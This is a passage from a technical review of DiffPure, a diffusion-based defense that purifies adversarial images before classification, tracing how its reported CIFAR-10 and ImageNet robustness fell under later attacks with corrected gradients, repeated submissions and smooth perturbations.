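$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixel values and on $\delta$, and $C_s$ comes from an assumed limit on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$ because more noise erases more of the picture. Nie and colleagues conclude that an intermediate $t^*$ adds enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the content.

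That is plausible, but the second theorem only supports the upper limit. Its bound is lowest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure does nothing and leaves the attack in place. *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* also points out that the bound is larger than the attack itself. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$ and 95% probability, the first two terms alone allow a typical change of about 71 per pixel value, compared with the attacker's 8. Even a tight bound wouldn't guarantee the right label, since adversarial examples are very close to the images they came from.

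The best amount of noise also differs between images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives the example of an image of a dog that the classifier labels "dog" after purification with 60 steps of noise but "frog" after 100, the setting Nie and colleagues chose. The purified images may look the same to a person.

### Computing gradients through a hundred steps

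A proper white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step. Computing it the usual way takes a lot of memory, which had limited tests of earlier purification methods.

Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. It starts from the purified image and the loss gradient there, then retraces the denoising process from $t=0$ back to $t^*$ using the same random noise. At each step it recovers the previous image and updates the gradient. Only the current image and gradient have to stay in memory, so 100 steps need no more memory than ten.

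However, the retraced images are only approximate, because the steps have a finite size. Errors in them can make the gradient wrong, which weakens the attack and makes the defense look better than it is. Nie and colleagues checked the method on their bell-curve example, where they knew the exact gradient, and the error shrank as the steps got smaller. They also found that cutting the step size to a tenth barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. Both checks are sensible, but the first involves one number and an exact score, which is far easier than 3,072 pixel values and a trained network.

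The adjoint gradients made a large difference. DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA, which uses approximate gradients, combined with EOT. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients reduced this to 70.64%. The best earlier purification method had scored 70.0% against BPDA with EOT, and it might well have lost a similar amount under a stronger attack.

### DiffPure's results under attack

Because the attacks were slow, Nie and colleagues tested robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images instead of the whole test set. They averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, though for attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel value, accuracy had already stopped falling with five runs. They ran two versions of AutoAttack, one meant for random defenses and one mainly for deterministic defenses, and reported whichever gave the lower accuracy. In a few cases, the version for deterministic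 defenses was stronger.

| Dataset and classifier | Attack budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, under attack | Best baseline without extra data, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.5 in straight-line length | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 per pixel value | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
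| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 per pixel value | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

The baselines all use adversarial training. DiffPure leads by 5.4 percentage points in the first row, while the results in the second row are nearly equal. The paper gives an error of ±0.39 points for the 70.64%, but this covers only variation between random seeds. With 512 images, the choice of images adds a margin of about ±4 points. Most of the comparisons are more reliable than that margin suggests, because the researchers tested the baselines on the same images. The exception is the DeiT-S baseline, whose figure comes from another paper.

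The most striking results are for attacks that a defender hadn't prepared for. Nie and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-10, including StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of place instead of changing their colors. DiffPure used the same $t^*$ of 0.125 against all three:

| Defense (ResNet-50) | Clean | 8/255 per pixel value | Straight-line length 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on per-pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
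| Adversarial training on straight-line length | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training meant for unseen attacks | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Adversarial training on one attack gave little protection against some of the others, while DiffPure beat every baseline in every column. The size of its lead is less certain, because the baseline figures come from earlier papers and the 49.0% is far below the 65.24% reached by the best adversarial training with a different network in the main comparison.

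Nie and colleagues also looked for signs that their attacks were failing. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left DiffPure with 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the gradient attack, as expected. Adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier had almost no effect on DiffPure, which kept 89.58% accuracy. SAP did worse on this kind of check, since attacks using its own gradients were weaker than attacks using the undefended network's. Nie and colleagues take the Square Attack result as direct evidence that misleading gradients weren't protecting DiffPure, but this goes too far. Square Attack compares the model's answers to slightly different images, and a random defense makes those comparisons unreliable too, so both attacks could be weak.

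One experiment adds to this concern. When the researchers replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%. They suggest that less randomness leaves the system more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The extra randomness could be removing more of the attack or only making the attacker's gradients worse.

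The bell-curve example suggests that at least some of the protection is real. With a variance of 0.01, deterministic denoising lets 28% of a change to the input through. The random version lets 8% through, because fresh noise keeps overwriting what the input contained. But the example doesn't show how much of the 31-point difference is real.

Nie and colleagues state two limitations of DiffPure. It is too slow for real-time use. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA V100 processor takes 10.56 seconds, 190 times as long as with the classifier alone, and classifying one ImageNet image with $t^* = 0.15$ takes 17.14 seconds. DiffPure also can't defend against corruptions that change an image's colors, because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

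## How much of DiffPure's reported robustness survived later tests?

About two thirds of DiffPure's reported robustness survived later tests under the original test's rules. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Later tests with better gradients found between 45% and 49%. Accuracy falls further when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, and almost to zero under smooth changes that the original budget doesn't allow. DiffPure still did much better than SAP, but worse at this budget than the best adversarially trained models.

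### Better gradients

The original attack used the adjoint method, which saves memory by retracing the denoising steps approximately. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shorter denoising process and used them to attack the full one. The shorter process removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of 100 small ones, so it fits in memory (a 40 GB processor could handle up to 20 steps). Its gradients are slightly wrong for the full process, but they make a much stronger attack. When Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 random runs at each step (EOT), DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against adjoint gradients but only 46.84% against gradients from the shorter process.

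They found a similar problem with SODEF, another defense whose original tests used adjoint gradients. With direct gradients, its accuracy fell to 49.28%, below the 53.69% that the same classifier kept without SODEF. The tests with adjoint gradients had not shown that SODEF made the classifier less robust.

The choice of attack also affected the measured robustness. Nie and colleagues had relied on AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained models. Even when Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with the better gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy. One possible reason the attack didn't lower accuracy further is that AutoAttack adjusts its step size by checking whether the loss is still rising, and in a random defense the loss also varies by chance.

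Other results held up better. For changes with a straight-line length of up to 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% accuracy under attack, slightly above the original 78.58%. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured 38.71% with a ResNet-50 classifier, down from the original 40.93%. The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because that attack took only 20 steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar purifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 46.92% under an attack with 20 steps and ten runs per step, but 35.31% with 200 steps and 20 runs per step. The longer attack took about a week on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images.

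Later attackers computed gradients through all 100 steps. This takes little memory if they store only the intermediate images and rebuild the calculation for one step at a time while working backward. *DiffAttack* does this and also gives the attack a second goal, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at time $t$, $x'_t$ is the partly denoised image at the same noise level, $d$ is the distance between them, and $w(t)$ is a weight. Pushing the two images apart gives the attack a signal in the middle of the process, so it depends less on a gradient that passes through every step. The paper reports that accuracy is more than 20 points lower than under the best earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255.

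Ordinary PGD may be enough, though. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, ran it with full gradients, 200 steps and 20 runs per step, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy with a larger classifier. Doubling the runs or steps made almost no difference. For the same classifier, Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%, and Lee and Kim 51.13%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the earlier full-gradient code. For example, rounding in some of it could make the time steps differ between the forward and backward calculations. After they fixed these faults, only ten attack steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%. They compare this with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, but that figure is for an improved version of DiffPure, and the ordinary version had scored 55.96%. Kassis and colleagues also found that, with correct gradients, DiffAttack's second goal gave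 no clear advantage on CIFAR-10 and did worse than the standard attack on ImageNet.

| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Attack | Gradients | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shorter process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Shorter process | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, larger classifier | PGD with EOT | Full | 45.83% |
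| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, ten steps | Full, corrected | 48.05% |

BPDA, the attack that broke SAP, works poorly against DiffPure. It ignores the purifier when computing gradients, and in Lee and Kim's tests it left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion purifiers change clean images substantially, while blurring and JPEG compression barely alter them. A change to the input therefore reaches the classifier in a different form, or hardly at all, and BPDA doesn't account for this.

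The same study made adversarial examples without access to DiffPure, using a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and then tested them on DiffPure. At a perturbation size of 4/255, on 500 photographs, examples made using BPDA with EOT succeeded 15.8% of the time, while those made using PGD with gradients through the three steps succeeded 63.6% of the time. Keeping DiffPure's details secret therefore wouldn't help much. Nie and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier barely affected DiffPure, but an attacker can easily choose a better substitute, such as the simple purifier.

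### Is the randomness doing the work?

Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure's noise drowns out the attack. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling the attacker which random values the defense would draw, which a white-box attacker normally doesn't know. With those values, the attacker can treat DiffPure as an ordinary fixed network and doesn't need to average over random draws. An attacker could get the values in practice by learning the seed of the random number generator.

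They tested two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One uses the DDPM sampler and adds fresh noise while denoising, as the original does. The other uses the DDIM sampler and is random only when it first adds noise to the image. When the attacker knew that first noise, the DDIM version lost almost all of its robustness, while the DDPM version kept a large part. When the attacker also knew the denoising noise, the DDPM version lost most of its robustness too. Both versions had added the same amount of noise to the image, so their different results in the first test suggest that drowning out the attack was not the main protection.

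Liu and colleagues conclude that DiffPure mostly avoids attacks through randomness and isn't very good at removing them. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that DiffPure fails against the usual attacker, who doesn't know the random settings. Suppose a defense has ten equally likely settings, and each has its own adversarial change that works on no other setting. An attacker who knows the setting always succeeds, but one who has to guess succeeds only 10% of the time. Dhillon and colleagues used game theory to argue that SAP would have this kind of benefit. The benefit lasts as long as the settings stay secret and no single change works on many of them. The retests show that one change often works on many, since PGD with averaged gradients fooled DiffPure on about half the images.

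In the original tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 31 points lower when it denoised without adding fresh noise. Li and colleagues' results also help explain this gap. Using full gradients and a larger classifier, they measured 45.83% robust accuracy for the DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise, and 41.21% for DDIM, which doesn't. The samplers differ somewhat from those in the original comparison, but most of the 31-point gap probably arose because the original attack handled the extra randomness badly. DDIM also kept 41.41% with a single denoising step, so much of DiffPure's slow processing may be unnecessary.

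### One attempt or many

Most of these tests purify the finished adversarial image once and check the label, which can be misleading when the defense is random. Suppose every attacked image has a 20% chance of being mislabeled each time DiffPure purifies it. A test with one purification per image would measure a robust accuracy of about 80%. But if the attacker can submit each image ten times, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the images get the right label every time. If the defender instead purifies each image ten times, about 97% get the right label in at least six of the ten.

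Kassis and colleagues call the one-purification test statistically invalid, which goes too far. One run is weak evidence about a particular image, but one run on each of hundreds of images gives a fair estimate of average accuracy. However, this average only applies to an attacker who gets a single try, and some systems, such as spam filters, may allow unlimited tries.

The 2024 attack DiffHammer introduced a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. The justification is a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues applied this rule and several others to DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with corrected gradients:

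| Rule for a correct answer | Classifier | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 purifications of the finished image are right | WideResNet-28-10 | 30.86% |
| All ten purifications are right at every attack step | WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% |
| The majority of ten purifications is right | WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45% |

The 17.19% figure needs careful interpretation because the attack runs for up to 100 steps and stops as soon as it succeeds, so an image can go through up to 1,000 purifications. Even an image with a 1% chance of error each time would almost certainly fail at least once. An attacker can run these trials on their own copy of the system, but an error caused by lucky noise there doesn't carry over to the real system, which draws fresh noise. The 30.86% figure better reflects what happens when someone submits one finished image many times.

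DiffHammer had reported 36.91% for PGD under the ten-purification rule and 22.66% for its specialized attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to faulty gradients. With corrected gradients, the specialized attack reached 10.16%, but they consider differences in this range noise.

Majority voting is more accurate than the stricter rules, but it doesn't beat the 45% to 49% measured with one purification. Voting raises accuracy on images that DiffPure usually gets right and lowers it on images that it usually gets wrong. If an image has a 60% chance of a wrong label, one purification still gets it right 40% of the time, but a large vote would usually get it wrong if the errors agree on a label. Lee and Kim had similarly found that combining several purifications raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

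DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet was 43.18% with the DeiT-S classifier and perturbations of up to 4/255. In a later test that purified each image eight times, accuracy was 32.81% by majority vote and 21.09% when a single misclassification counted as a failure.

### Smooth changes outside the original budget

There is a theoretical argument for why purification should work, which Kassis and colleagues quote from the DensePure paper. With a perfect diffusion model, the chance that DiffPure turns an input $x_a$ into a purified image $\hat{x}$ is proportional to

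$$p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x_a\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $p(\hat{x})$ is the probability of $\hat{x}$ among natural images, and $\alpha$ depends on the amount of noise, as before. The output should therefore look natural and stay close to the input. Kassis and colleagues reply that the real denoising network is imperfect, and that an attacker who follows gradients through it can steer it toward bad outputs. Their theorem describes this as the attacker adjusting the network's weights, which is confusing because the weights never change. The attacker controls the input, and through it every later denoising step.

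They then designed an attack to get past majority votes. Most attacks change each pixel separately, so the changes look like noise and DiffPure's own noise can mask them. The new attack first adds a direct change to the image, then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, using a separate set of learned weights for every pixel. The resulting changes are smooth and spread over many pixels. In the DiffPure paper's bell-curve example, the changes that survived best also resembled natural variation.

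Under majority vote, this attack cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers. However, the attack limits the change to each image by LPIPS instead of the budgets of 8/255 or 4/255. LPIPS uses the internal features of a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The limit was 0.05, which Kassis and colleagues say earlier work had shown to be imperceptible.

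The other tests had already refuted the 70.64% claim. These results count instead against the broader claim that DiffPure protects against unforeseen attacks. Nie and colleagues had supported that claim partly with StAdv, an attack that also ignores the per-pixel budget and against which DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy. Adversarial training didn't protect against the smooth attack either, as an adversarially trained classifier fell to 0.78% accuracy.

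### How DiffPure compares with adversarial training now

Li and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers on three kinds of attack. They used AutoAttack for the trained classifiers and PGD with EOT for the purifiers, since each is the stronger attack on that type of defense. In this comparison, DiffPure used DDIM with five denoising steps. ADBM is their own version of DiffPure, for which they trained the diffusion model further to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones.

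| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Clean | 8/255 per pixel value | Total change of 12 | Straight-line length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The total change in the fourth column is the sum of the changes to all values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained model was trained only against the per-pixel attack, where it leads DiffPure by 28.5 points. DiffPure is well ahead on the other two, so it does have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks at these budgets, though not against the smooth changes. The 2023 model also trained on about 50 million images generated by diffusion models, which suggests that, for the per-pixel attack, diffusion models are more useful for producing training data than for purification.

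In Lee and Kim's tests at 8/255, putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained model lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported, again using adjoint gradients, that the combination improved robustness.

Many attempts to improve on DiffPure have done badly in later tests. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack behind this figure left out the gradients through the guidance. With the correct gradients, robust accuracy under majority vote was 25.78%. More modest improvements look more plausible, such as the one Liu and colleagues got by also training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under PGD with 200 steps and 20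 runs.

The most ambitious recent claim comes from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. TARO adjusts the image over about 20 updates. In each one it adds noise at a low and a high level and denoises both copies, giving a detailed estimate $u_f$ and a smoother one $u_c$. It then moves the image toward

$$u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$$

with $\gamma = 1.4$ in most tests. The smoother estimate should contain less of the attack, and the difference between the two restores detail. TARO kept 88.27% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with EOT, but the attack approximated the gradients through those updates. With full gradients and AutoAttack, it kept 71.09% on 128 images. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.50%, and it kept 90.10% against the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, on 64 images per trial.

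Wesego and Rooshenas, who developed TARO, ran all of these tests, and there are reasons to expect lower figures from other researchers. AutoAttack was the weaker attack on DiffPure. An earlier purifier called Score-Opt kept 74.22% in the same full-gradient test, but Li and colleagues measured 13.28% for a method they list as ScoreOpt, using PGD and a larger classifier. CLIPure is another purifier that works by repeated updates, and its reported 91.1% fell to 0% when Wesego and Rooshenas computed the gradients through those updates properly.

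### What a certificate adds

DensePure, which Anandkumar also co-authored, avoids this problem by proving a lower bound on robustness. It builds on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many copies of an image with different random noise. DensePure uses a diffusion model to clean the copies before classifying them. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

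$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers changes with a straight-line length of up to 0.32, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74.

More copies help only a little, because the defender has to estimate $p$ from the votes. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, and the guarantee would reach only 0.95. More noise would extend the guarantee but also destroy more of the picture. Kassis and colleagues leave certified defenses out of their tests because these defenses cover only small changes and need thousands of samples for each image. At DiffPure's original speed of 10.56 seconds per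 image, purifying 10,000 copies one after another would take more than a day.
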